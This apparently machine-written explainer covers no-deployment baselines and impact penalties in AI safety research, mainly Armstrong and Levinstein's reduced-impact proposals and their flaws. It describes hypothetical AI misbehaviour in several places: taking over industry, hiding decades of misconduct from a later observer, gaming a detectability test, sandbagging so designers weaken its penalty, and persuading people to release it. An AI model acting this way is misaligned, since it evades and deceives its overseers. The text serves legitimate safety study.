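# Judging an AI by Comparison with a World in Which It Was Never Deployed

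## Why compare an AI's world with a world that lacks it

A no-deployment baseline is the world as it would have gone if nobody had built or switched on a particular AI system. AI safety researchers compare this baseline with the world in which the system runs, and treat the difference as the system's effect. Nobody observes the world without the system, so someone has to model or estimate it.

The comparison has three main uses. A designer can write it into an AI's goal, as a penalty for changing things. An evaluator can use it to test whether a system leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. And a company deciding whether to release a new model can use it to judge how much danger the model adds. The penalty came first. It was introduced because designers cannot list everything an AI should leave alone.

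### The vase and the unfinished list

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the direct route is quicker and the reward gives the vase no value. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the AI causes that its task did not require.

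The designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short-circuit an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for learning agents, Leike and colleagues (2017) similarly objected that writing out all the constraints is very laborious and the resulting list is brittle.

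The list gets longer as systems become more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagined a designer who starts with a clause against killing people, then needs one against imprisoning them, then another against reducing their happiness or sense of liberty. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Low impact* (2016) that a blacklist covers only the forbidden effects its author thought of, so it can fail when the AI becomes able to affect something new.

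Broader rules do not obviously help. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher considered Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Because people come to harm all the time, a very powerful robot that followed this law literally might put everyone into an artificial coma.

Language models that operate office software now cause more ordinary side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A model asked to reply to a customer's email might also add a comment to a linked internal ticket. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, but much of that came from ambiguous requests, where any change made before a clarifying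 question counted as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, it was 4.1%.

To score those runs, the researchers had to specify which objects and fields the model could alter in each task. They could do this for 201 tasks built from 47 templates, but nobody can do it in advance for everything on a working computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined incident reports and found that 42% of cases involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. One agent removed the entire set of programming tools while trying to fix a missing header file. Incident reports cannot show how often such accidents happen, but they show that the damage is often to things the task never mentioned.

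### What "change as little as possible" leaves out

Instead of a list, the designer could tell the robot to move the box and otherwise change as little as possible. That instruction is incomplete because it doesn't specify what counts as a change. Suppose the robot starts at noon, and while it is working, an office worker comes in and drinks a cup of coffee that was on the desk. The cup is now empty, which is a change from noon but not from how the room would have been without the robot, since the worker would have drunk the coffee anyway. To give "change" a definite meaning, the designer has to pick a world to compare with, called the baseline.

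Most work on this problem uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its behaviour. A *state* is a description of the environment at one moment, such as where the box is, whether the vase is whole, and how much coffee is in the cup. An *action* is something the robot can do in one time step. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state, and a *reward* is the number the robot receives for what it does. Training changes the policy to favour actions that bring more reward over time.

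In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) defined doing nothing as an action with the same effect as turning the robot off for that time step. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different, such as "The vase would be whole if the robot had stayed still."

With these terms the instruction becomes a formula. At each step the robot receives

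total reward = task reward − β × (deviation from the baseline)

The subtracted amount is the impact penalty, and the number β sets its weight relative to the task. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Its designer does not want a penalty heavy enough to prevent this. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs is smaller than the large reward for the omelette.

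Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, divided any such proposal into three parts:

- **The baseline** is the world, real or imagined, with which the designer compares the actual outcome.
- **The deviation measure** is the rule that turns the difference between the two worlds into a number. It might count broken objects, or add up how far each object has moved. The choice matters even for trivial things: Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan could count as a constant feature of the room or as a constantly changing one.
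- **The world model** predicts what happens in both worlds. Before the robot steps forward, it needs a forecast of the room after the step and a forecast of the baseline room.

The baseline, the deviation measure and the world model are worth distinguishing because a fault in any of them can produce the same accident. If a robot with an impact penalty still breaks a vase, the designer may have picked a baseline in which the vase breaks anyway, the deviation measure may give vases no weight, or the world model may have failed to predict the fall. Each fault needs its own repair. A better deviation measure won't help if the robot can't predict that its elbow will hit the vase.

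### Four baselines for one room

Four baselines recur in the literature. We can tell them apart by looking at the office at ten past twelve, when the robot has just set the box down.

| Baseline | The world used for comparison | What that world contains |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | The world exactly as it was when the AI began | The room at noon: box in its old place, vase whole, cup full |
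| Idle baseline | The world as it would have gone had the AI been running but done nothing from the start | Box in its old place, vase whole, cup empty, robot standing still |
| No-deployment baseline | The world as it would have gone if nobody had built the AI or switched it on | Vase whole, cup empty, no working robot; perhaps the worker has carried the box across by hand |
| Stepwise baseline | The world as it would go if the AI did nothing instead of its latest action, recomputed at every step | Everything the robot has done so far, except that it is still holding the box |

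The stepwise baseline is reset each time the robot acts. When the robot is one pace from the vase, the baseline is a room in which it stops there. If it walks on and breaks the vase, the next baseline already includes the broken pieces.

The idle and no-deployment baselines are easy to confuse, partly because many papers call both the "inaction baseline". A footnote in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) separates them because an AI's mere presence can influence its surroundings. In the office, people may leave the box alone because they expect the robot to deal with it, even if the robot never moves.

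### Where the idea came from

Much of the early work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher there, looked for ways to shape what an AI is motivated to do rather than build barriers around it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. The threat alone would give the AI a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's motivation to remove this reason.

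Armstrong extended the approach to side effects in a 2012 blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Armstrong argued that if an AI has little impact, a world without it would look much like the actual one, suggested building a measure of that similarity into the AI's goal, and asked readers for mathematical help. A 2013 follow-up, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, said more simply that the future should be roughly the same whether or not anyone turned the AI on.

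The follow-up also connected reduced impact with "domesticity", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that it is extremely hard to specify how a very capable AI should behave in the world in general, but that it might be feasible for one particular situation. Designers could therefore try to motivate the system to confine itself to what Bostrom called "acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". Domesticity is broader than reduced impact because it covers any limit on what an AI is motivated to interfere with. Comparing the AI's world with one that lacks it is one way to make such a limit precise, and Armstrong and Levinstein developed this comparison into a formal proposal in 2015.

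*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, then presented side effects as a research problem for mainstream machine learning. It credited earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents" and changed the comparison. Its passive alternative was a robot that stands in place without moving its motors, which is closer to the idle baseline than to Armstrong's missing AI. Later experiments mostly used the same kind of comparison, probably because a do-nothing action is easy to program into a small simulated room. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind used such rooms to study the baseline and the deviation measure separately.

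New methods still start from impact penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a penalty for actions that substantially change an agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Its main addition is to replace the fixed weight, β in the formula above, with one that adjusts during operation and comes with formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

### From a penalty to a test of harm

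An impact penalty counts changes, but people often care about whether someone ends up worse off, which also depends on a comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) showed why with a medical example. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another drug cures 80% and kills 20%.

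The two drugs have the same survival rate, but half of the patients killed by the more dangerous drug, or one in ten of all those treated, would have lived without treatment. The milder drug kills nobody who would otherwise have survived. Richens and colleagues assigned the drugs expected harms of 0.1 and 0. Survival statistics alone don't show this difference, because estimating what would have happened to the same patients without treatment requires a causal model of the disease and the drugs.

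Counterfactual harm here means how much worse off someone is than they would have been under a specified alternative. A world in which the AI was never deployed is one of several possible alternatives. Richens and colleagues suggested comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent doctor's treatment with standard clinical practice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise measures harm against a default decision.

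*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an entire deployment with a world in which nobody deploys the agent. The "baseline value" is the expected value of that world, judged by the designer's own preferences. An agent that does worse than this is detrimental. A robot that only knocks over a vase would be detrimental but hardly catastrophic, so the paper adds a second, much lower reference point for measuring how bad an outcome is.

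Their toy example also shows how much a world without an AI can differ from one frozen at the moment of decision. They simulated a small grid that people were already improving before anyone considered deploying an agent. The baseline value was about 7.8, of which 4.1 reflected the state of the grid at the moment of decision and 3.7 came from improvements people would go on to make by themselves. The numbers are illustrative, but an agent that kept this grid as it found it would still count as detrimental, because it would have prevented those improvements.

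The relevant measure in release decisions is marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. For these decisions, the baseline is usually a world that already contains other AI systems. For example, under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer about to publish a model's weights for anyone to download would compare the model with existing tools and proprietary models.

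### The case for the approach

An AI that is never turned on breaks nothing, acquires no resources and deceives nobody. Armstrong and Levinstein started from the assumption that such an AI has very low impact, and inferred that an active AI should also have low impact if it leaves the world much as it would have been without it. The argument does not depend on the AI having a good goal. A sufficiently powerful AI told to make paperclips might take over the Earth's resources to make more of them, but with a working impact penalty, it would make a few and stop. In 2012, Armstrong saw a further benefit, that people would have time to correct errors in a system's design before those errors did much damage.

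The approach could also spare designers the hardest part of their job. Lindner and colleagues divided a full reward into a part for the task, which is relatively easy to write, and a part for everything else in the environment, which has to cover every way the AI could disturb the world. But people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, for example by putting vases where they want them. As Amodei and colleagues observed, a random change to such a place is more likely to be very bad than very good. A penalty on large changes can therefore roughly substitute for a long list of human preferences that nobody has written down.

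Naiff and Goel illustrated the hope with a task devised by Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate and do nothing else. Making the strawberries identical would take abilities far beyond present technology. The requirement to do nothing else is a demand for low impact, which ought to be easier to specify than the full range of human values.

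Even this easier task requires value judgments. Someone has to decide which changes count, since every action moves air and every working machine gives off heat. Yudkowsky thought "low impact" probably has a simpler core than "avoid bad impacts", but conceded that nobody yet knew how to state that core compactly.

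## The original formal proposal and its measures of difference

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote their paper in 2015 and posted it in 2017. Armstrong's announcement, *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), presented it as a write-up of various ideas, many of which had first appeared in Armstrong's blog posts. The paper gives an AI a goal of the form

U = u − μR

This is the impact-penalty formula with different letters. Here u is the task score, R is the deviation from the no-deployment baseline, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is the weight earlier written as β. Most of the work is in defining R, and the rest is in getting something useful out of an AI that gives R substantial weight.

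### The goal and the switch

The task score u has a ceiling, and the AI should be able to get close to it without much difficulty. If an AI instead earned a point for every paperclip, without limit, a plan that produced enough paperclips could outweigh any finite penalty. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the example AI earns nothing for paperclips after the first thousand, so more activity past that point can only lower its overall score.

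Armstrong and Levinstein put no ceiling on R, because more impact should always bring a larger penalty. But their first formula for R is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, and μ has to be large enough to make up for that.

The proposal defines the baseline using an event X, in which the AI is successfully switched on by a signal sent down a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. If the signal fails (not-X), the AI stays off. The AI compares the probabilities of various futures given X with their probabilities given not-X. The low probability of not-X doesn't matter, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is.

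The paper also puts the AI in a sealed box so that people cannot see whether it is running. Any visible effect then comes from the AI's decisions, not from people's reactions to its existence.

Even so, the two futures will differ. A running computer moves particles that would otherwise have stayed put, and these disturbances spread. Some will have large consequences by chance. In the paper's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to call this high impact, because any number of trivial events could have swung the same election, so they count only changes that someone could have predicted from knowing that the AI was on.

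### Sorting worlds into cells

A description of a world down to its particles always shows whether the AI is running, so no exact world is possible both with the AI on and with it off. Comparing probabilities world by world would therefore show a complete difference even for an AI that did nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein's main answer is coarse-graining, which means grouping worlds that are alike in chosen respects. They pick a huge number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if all these variables have the same values in both. Writing V for one such set of values, the penalty is

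R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|

For each cell, the AI estimates the probability of ending up there if it is on and if it is off, and takes the gap between the two. R is the largest gap.

A two-variable example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the Shanghai stock exchange closes up or down, and the air pressure in Dhaka is high or low.

| Cell | AI off | AI on, makes a few paperclips | AI on, takes over industry |
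|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai up, Dhaka high | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Shanghai up, Dhaka low | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shanghai down, Dhaka high | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Shanghai down, Dhaka low | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If the AI makes a few paperclips, the gaps are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0, so R is 0.01. If it takes over industry, the gaps are 0.25, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, so R is 0.30.

The real proposal calls for millions or billions of variables. An AI that gains great power will probably disturb some of them, and each new variable multiplies the number of cells it has to keep in balance. By the paper's own account, a sufficiently powerful AI could eventually set every variable to any value, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains that much power.

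Nobody has to measure all these quantities, because the AI estimates their probabilities itself. The definitions don't have to be exact either. "The closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange" could mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds with no exchange. But a designer must leave out variables tied directly to whether the AI was switched on. The AI's own electricity use would immediately reveal this, whereas a whole county's electricity use might be acceptable.

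Yudkowsky objected to the 2012 version in the comments under the post, arguing that an AI with this goal would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the accidental effects of its own existence and force the world back towards its baseline. Another commenter replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes. Shuffling electrons inside a computer might lead to a hurricane, but as far as the AI can tell, it doesn't make one more likely, so the AI has nothing to cancel.

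A third commenter then described an effect that the AI could predict. Researchers ask it whether a certain program ever halts. The AI predicts that answering "yes" will prove a theorem, which will lead to new physics and then to a new way of producing energy. Refusing to answer might reveal just as much. The AI now has a large effect to suppress. The defender's remaining suggestion was to penalise only effects within the next hour and read the answer after that. The AI would then have no reason to suppress the answer's consequences, but only because the penalty would exclude them.

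The designer also has to choose which variables to compare. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that billions of miscellaneous facts would catch any large change. Naiff and Goel doubted that a natural list of large physical objects would work, and repeated an example of Armstrong's. In it, an AI's work slightly unbalances the Earth, which shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The designer therefore has to favour variables that people care about. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna agreed that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values.

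### What the largest gap misses

The maximum in the formula causes a separate problem, because a large change spread over many cells can receive a tiny penalty. Suppose that without the AI, the future is equally likely to fall into any of N cells, so each has probability 1/N. The AI then moves all of this probability, in equal shares, to N other cells. Every future that was possible before is now impossible, but the gap in each of the 2N cells is only 1/N. With a million cells, R is 0.000001, which is one ten-thousandth of the table's penalty for making a few paperclips.

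Raising μ does not fix this. An AI that moved the whole share of just one original cell to one new cell would also have an R of 1/N, so the formula penalizes changing one possible future in a million as much as changing all of them.

Total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is half the sum of all the gaps, and it distinguishes these cases. It is ½ × 2N × 1/N = 1, its maximum, for the complete change and 1/N for the single cell. In the table, it is 0.01 for the few paperclips and 0.40 for the takeover. Armstrong's 2012 post added up the gaps over all cells, which gives twice the total variation distance. The 2015 paper uses the largest gap instead, though it mentions that "softer" versions could also work.

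The maximum still detects an AI that steers the world towards one outcome, because that concentrates probability in a few cells. It is worse at detecting changes that move probability to entirely different outcomes but leave the future as uncertain as before. Adding variables makes this worse, since 30 yes-or-no variables already produce more than a billion cells.

Total variation is also flawed, because it ignores how far apart two cells are. Suppose one variable is the number of paperclips in a drawer, which would certainly have been 40 without the AI. If the AI adds one, every possible future moves to a new cell, and the distance is 1, the same as if the AI had destroyed the city.

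Naiff and Goel's restatement compares the values of the variables instead of the probabilities of cells, so 41 paperclips would count as close to 40. But their example formula averages the difference between the actual and baseline values, and Armstrong had warned against something similar in 2012. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, whether or not the AI is on. The AI then has no predictable effect on where the storm hits. But if we draw one possible world with the AI and one without it, the storm will hit different towns about half the time, and averaging those differences would count them as an effect of the AI. Armstrong advised estimating the probabilities with and without the AI first, then subtracting one from the other.

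### How much the switch matters to other goals

Armstrong and Levinstein's next measure is based on how much we learn about the future from knowing that someone switched the AI on. We learn a great deal if the AI has taken over the world, but if it has made a few paperclips, that fact should be no more important than countless others.

To measure importance, they imagine a large collection of utility functions, each of which scores futures according to some goal. One might care about rice harvests and another about the number of people who speak Welsh. The AI then calculates

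R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not-X)|

where u′ is one of these functions, E is its expected value, and S is some set of other facts about the world. R is the biggest difference that the switch makes to any of the goals, given any of the sets of facts.

The facts in S can expose effects that would otherwise cancel out. Suppose an AI would raise the price of rice after a wet spring and lower it by the same amount after a dry one. The expected price doesn't change when averaged over both kinds of spring. But if S includes the fact that the spring was wet, the expected price is higher with the AI than without it.

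The collection should contain nearly everything people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or some other superintelligence, could choose a class of functions likely to include real human values, and that designers could add a variety of others to cover possible gaps. This relies on a very capable system's judgment about human values before the penalty has made any such system safe.

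The designers must also exclude any function that depends directly on whether the AI is on, since switching it on would change that function's value enormously. A function that depends on warm air in the AI's room is nearly as bad, so it is hard to say where the exclusion should end. The paper also doesn't give the functions a common scale. They need one because multiplying a utility function by a thousand leaves the goal unchanged but multiplies its contribution to R by a thousand.

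A contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019), an online discussion, raised the related worry that measures that ignore human values are likely to respond mostly to heat, air currents and the positions of molecules. The contributor thought it might help if the AI couldn't perceive such details. Worlds that differed only in their air molecules would then look the same to it, which amounts to coarse-graining through the AI's senses.

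Armstrong's 2012 post had tried another way of using information, which was to check whether the AI changes which present facts are important. The later paper dropped this approach. In an ordinary year, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If a superintelligent AI is trying to take over, the pattern matters more. An AI penalized for such changes could use only facts that were going to matter anyway, and only to about the same degree. Armstrong found the idea promising but had no settled way to calculate importance.

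### Whether a later observer could tell

If we had a partial description of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, but could not tell from all the evidence available today whether they had existed, it would be fair to say that they had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same test to an AI.

The observer is a hypothetical, idealised reasoner with far more computing power than the AI. It examines a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years ahead, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. The AI's penalty depends on its own estimate of what this observer would conclude. In the simplest version, R is the expected difference between the probabilities of the observer's possible findings given X and given not-X, and the AI should bring R to zero.

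An observer with unlimited power and complete data might always detect the AI, however careful it had been. The paper therefore reveals the data gradually, in random samples, and measures the proportion the observer needs before the evidence is expected to be ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Evidence of that strength would make an initially undecided observer about 91% confident. The observer would almost immediately detect an AI that had covered the planet in factories, but might need most of the data to detect one that had added a few paperclips to a large pile.

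As printed, this formula is reversed. It sets R equal to the proportion of data needed, so R is close to 0 for an AI that is easy to find and close to 1 for one that is almost undetectable. Subtracting R from the task score would therefore penalise an AI for being hard to detect. Setting R to 1 minus that proportion corrects the error.

The authors also call the number ten somewhat arbitrary. *Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong 2014) had described a way to avoid an absolute standard for how hard the AI must be to detect. Two computers run in similarly shielded rooms. One runs the paperclip AI, and the other runs a harmless program that calculates digits of the number e until someone deletes it. Even the harmless program leaves some evidence, because running it gives off a little radiation. The AI counts as low impact if the observer would need just as much random data to detect it with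 90-to-1 evidence as to detect the harmless program with evidence of the same strength.

Armstrong saw that an AI could cheat by taking over, finding out whether the harmless program had run, and spreading that information across the universe along with its paperclips. Both computers would then be equally easy to detect. He suggested counting only evidence for the harmless program that isn't also evidence for the AI.

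A more obvious trick is for the AI to misbehave for 49 years and spend the last year tidying up before the observer looks. A reader suggested this in a comment on Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* (2013), which introduced the detectability test. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to recreate 49 years of art, engineering and human society, give people false memories, and catch up with light that had already left the solar system. The observer could have especially precise data about distant regions, which would make that light harder to hide. Armstrong also liked the reader's proposal to examine two dates, and suggested covering the whole period between them. These replies depend on a cover-up being physically difficult, since the measure would not penalize a perfect one.

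### Comparing the shapes of two futures

The last group of measures doesn't need a list of variables or goals. A powerful AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal may make the range of likely futures much narrower than it would be without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing the probability distributions over futures with and without the AI in general terms, by their averages, their spread, and the number and height of their peaks.

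The standard tool for comparing distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all worlds w, of

P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

Let P describe the exact worlds with the AI off, and Q the exact worlds with it on. Q gives zero probability to any world that P allows, because the AI is off in that world. The divergence divides P's probability by Q's, so it is infinite, and it is also infinite if P and Q are swapped. The penalty would therefore be infinite whether the AI made one paperclip or consumed the Earth.

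The infinity comes from comparing exact worlds. Across the four cells in the table, where every probability is above zero, the divergence of the AI-off distribution from the takeover distribution is about 0.53, and from the few-paperclips distribution about 0.0003 (using natural logarithms). But using cells again requires someone to choose the variables that define them.

Armstrong and Levinstein instead point to bounded Bregman divergences, a family of measures that can stay finite when two distributions do not overlap, but leave open whether these would work. One simple member of the family takes the difference between each world's probability with the AI on and with it off, then adds up the squares of these differences. Suppose there are a million equally likely exact worlds with the AI off, and a million different, equally likely ones with it on. The sum is then 0.000002. If the AI forces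 the future into a single world, the sum rises to about 1, so the measure registers how much an AI narrows the future. But it doesn't depend on how good or bad the new worlds are, and would still be 0.000002 if all million were terrible. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that the whole approach has this weakness, because an AI might produce a distribution with a reassuring shape while optimising the world for its own goal.

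### Turning down the penalty

All these measures count good changes as well as bad ones. Curing a disease is a large departure from the baseline, so an AI with a heavy enough penalty won't do it.

One response is for the designers to start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, and then lower it until the AI does something useful. The table shows how this is meant to work. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 on the task, making a few paperclips scores 0.9, and taking over industry scores 1. With μ at 100, making the paperclips nets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the AI stays idle. Once μ falls below 90, making a few paperclips beats doing nothing. The takeover becomes the better plan only when μ falls below about 0.34, so the designers have a wide range in which to stop.

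Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range may be much narrower. The designers might take a million steps through values of μ at which the AI does nothing, then skip over the safe range into danger with the next step. There may also be no safe range at all. News of even a modest success might affect AI research, economic policy and philosophy. Suppose this raises R for making a few paperclips from 0.01 to 0.29, while R for the takeover stays at 0.30. As μ comes down, the AI does nothing until μ reaches about 3.3, and then it takes over. Smaller steps would not help, because the modest plan earns less task score per unit of impact than the takeover does (0.9/0.29 is about 3.1, and 1/0.30 is about 3.3), so the AI never chooses it.

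The designers might also fail to notice that they had gone too far. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI may foresee long-term effects of its actions that people cannot. A reader of the 2013 post suggested that an AI might deliberately refuse to act so that the designers would keep lowering the weight until a later version was practically unrestricted. Armstrong thought a separate technique for blocking such cooperation between versions could prevent this.

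*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives a small, present-day example of the trade-off. Language-model agents did favours for one another, and some of these favours harmed an absent team. A penalty for that harm cut its rate among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Automatic checks that reported downstream errors did better. With the more informative version, harm fell to 20.7% and the agents granted 87% of favours. The penalty reduced useful work somewhat even though it covered only one named harm, which is an easier case than penalising all change.

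*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives a guarantee on the rate of violations. Such a guarantee is valuable when people can correct a violation, but less reassuring when the first one might be a takeover.

### Exempting the AI's message

Since the task is easier to specify than everything the AI should leave alone, Armstrong and Levinstein propose to allow one particular kind of impact explicitly. If the AI's job is to send a message O, they leave the contents of O out of the penalty:

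R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | not-X, O)|

Both sides of the comparison now contain the same message. In *Reduced impact AI*, the message gives the coordinates for a laser that will destroy an approaching comet. The AI compares a world in which it sent those coordinates with a world in which it was off and the same coordinates arrived by accident. The comet is destroyed in both, so saving the planet adds nothing to R. If the AI also escaped and began building factories, the worlds would differ in ways that the message did not cause, and the penalty would apply.

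The comparison makes sense only if the message could also occur when the AI is off, so the paper provides a backup system that produces random messages. In the 2013 post, the message came from a noisy gas whose fluctuations happened to type it out.

The chance of a particular 100-byte message appearing through such an accident is about one in 10^241. A good reasoner who saw a sensible message while the wire's signal was blocked would conclude that something else had switched the AI on. Armstrong credited Daniel Dewey with pointing this out, and changed the formula to specify that the gas had produced the message. A commenter argued that this wasn't enough, because the AI might still prefer a strange explanation in which someone had manipulated the gas, and might then act on a badly mistaken picture of the world. The commenter proposed keeping outputs very short and splitting a long answer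 into many one-bit questions.

The larger objection is that the message itself may be dangerous. It could contain instructions that cause a disaster when followed, or it could persuade someone to release the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this. Their method is meant to block every other way the AI could influence the world, so that the designers have only the message to worry about.

One reader asked how this was better than locking the AI in a box with a single output wire. Armstrong admitted that there was little difference for the moment. A box restricts what the AI can do, while the penalty changes what it has reason to do, and Armstrong hoped to develop that difference further. It already matters in one case that a box can't handle, where a stream of paperclips passes through the AI's room. The AI could add a few that nobody would notice, without any exemption from the penalty.

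### Conditioning on a later announcement

A coherent message also shows that the AI was on. To prevent this, Armstrong and Levinstein consider putting something else in the box that could send a coherent message if the AI stayed off. This substitute might be a person, a chatbot, or a computer simulation of a human brain. The AI could then also keep its impact low by imitating the substitute perfectly. An AI that did this would be safe, but no more useful than the substitute.

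The solution is to condition the penalty on the success of the advice rather than on the message. Suppose the AI's task is to recommend one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, a random choice replaces its recommendation. A year later, if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others, the designers make an announcement, A, that the advice was good. The penalty compares P(V | X, A) with P(V | not-X, A), so a world in which the AI gave excellent advice must resemble one in which a random choice turned out to be excellent.

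With the AI off, people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the best stock. The AI can raise that chance as far as its abilities allow without increasing R, as long as everything else looks as it would after a lucky guess. The paper calls the AI a "probability pump". It makes a good outcome more likely, but one that people might have reached without it.

An announcement is only loosely connected with what the designers want, and an AI whose goal was to bring about A might force someone to make the announcement. Armstrong and Levinstein reply that they use A only to pick out worlds in which the AI was off. No AI could corrupt the announcement in those worlds, so it is a reasonable sign of success there. An AI that bribed or threatened the announcer would make its own world less like the worlds where the AI was off.

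The reply depends on how likely A is without the AI, so the proposal requires that this probability not be too low. Suppose the designers have one chance in 10,000 of making the announcement by mistake. With a thousand stocks to choose from, about 9% of the AI-off worlds that contain the announcement contain a mistaken one, and the rest contain a real success. If the task is so hard that luck would achieve it only once in a million attempts, mistakes account for about 99%. The AI would then be keeping its world close to one in which the designers had announced a success by mistake. The method therefore works best for choosing among options people already have, and worst for tasks nobody could accomplish without the AI.

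## Which event is removed: never built, never switched on, or left idle

Every measure in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper relies on a comparison with a world without the AI. In that world, its makers might never have started work on it, they might have built it but not switched it on, or it might be running but doing nothing. The choice among these worlds can change the verdict on an AI even if its behaviour stays the same.

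### One night bus, three absences

Suppose a town replaces the driver of its last bus of the night with an AI. On the first night the AI drives well, and all 30 passengers get home by midnight. The table shows how much difference the AI made, depending on what we imagine happening instead.

| What we imagine instead | What happens that night | Home by midnight | Difference the AI made |
|---|---|---|---|
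| Nobody built the AI | The town still has its human driver | 30 | 0 |
| The town has the AI but never switches it on | The driver has already left, so the town cancels the bus, and 20 passengers find taxis | 20 | 10 |
| The AI runs but does nothing | The tracking app shows the bus as in service, so everyone waits at the stops | 0 | 30 |

If nobody had built the bus AI, its makers would also have spent three years on something else, perhaps a better railway signal. Under this baseline, the missing signal counts as an effect of the AI, which could reduce that part of its penalty only by supplying the signal itself. Anyone estimating the baseline also has to guess what the makers would have done in those three years.

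If the town buys the AI but never switches it on, the two worlds have the same history up to the first night. Armstrong and Levinstein chose this version and called it the most natural alternative. It suits a penalty, because the AI can't change anything that happened before it started. It is a poor test of whether the town should have bought the AI, because the driver has lost the job in both worlds, so the comparison doesn't count that loss.

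"Running but idle" is the least settled of the three. Naiff and Goel suggest that doing nothing could mean producing an empty string of text, which is clear enough for a chatbot, but it is less clear what doing nothing means for a car. Suppose you want to know how much the driver in front affects your journey. If you compare that driver with one who is asleep at the wheel, ordinary steering counts as preventing a crash. If you instead imagine that the driver never left the garage, the driver has delayed you by a few seconds at most. Krakovna and colleagues thought that "following the road" might be a better definition of inaction for a car, but such a definition is hard to generalize to every task.

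People also react to an idle AI. Yudkowsky's *Low impact* describes an AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had received its task and then done nothing. They would presumably have responded to an idle AI by looking for a bug, so the AI would have a reason to make them look for one that doesn't exist.

### A wire that might fail

Once an AI is running, it can be certain that someone switched it on. This makes it hard to calculate the probability of some future V if the AI had stayed off. The usual rule is

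P(V | not-X) = P(V and not-X) / P(not-X)

where not-X is the failed start. If not-X has a probability of zero, the result is 0/0, and no answer is better than any other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this the undefined conditional probability problem. That paper proposes asking a predictive AI what would happen if its own output had no influence, for example because someone deleted it at once. The problem appears when such an assumption contradicts the AI's training data.

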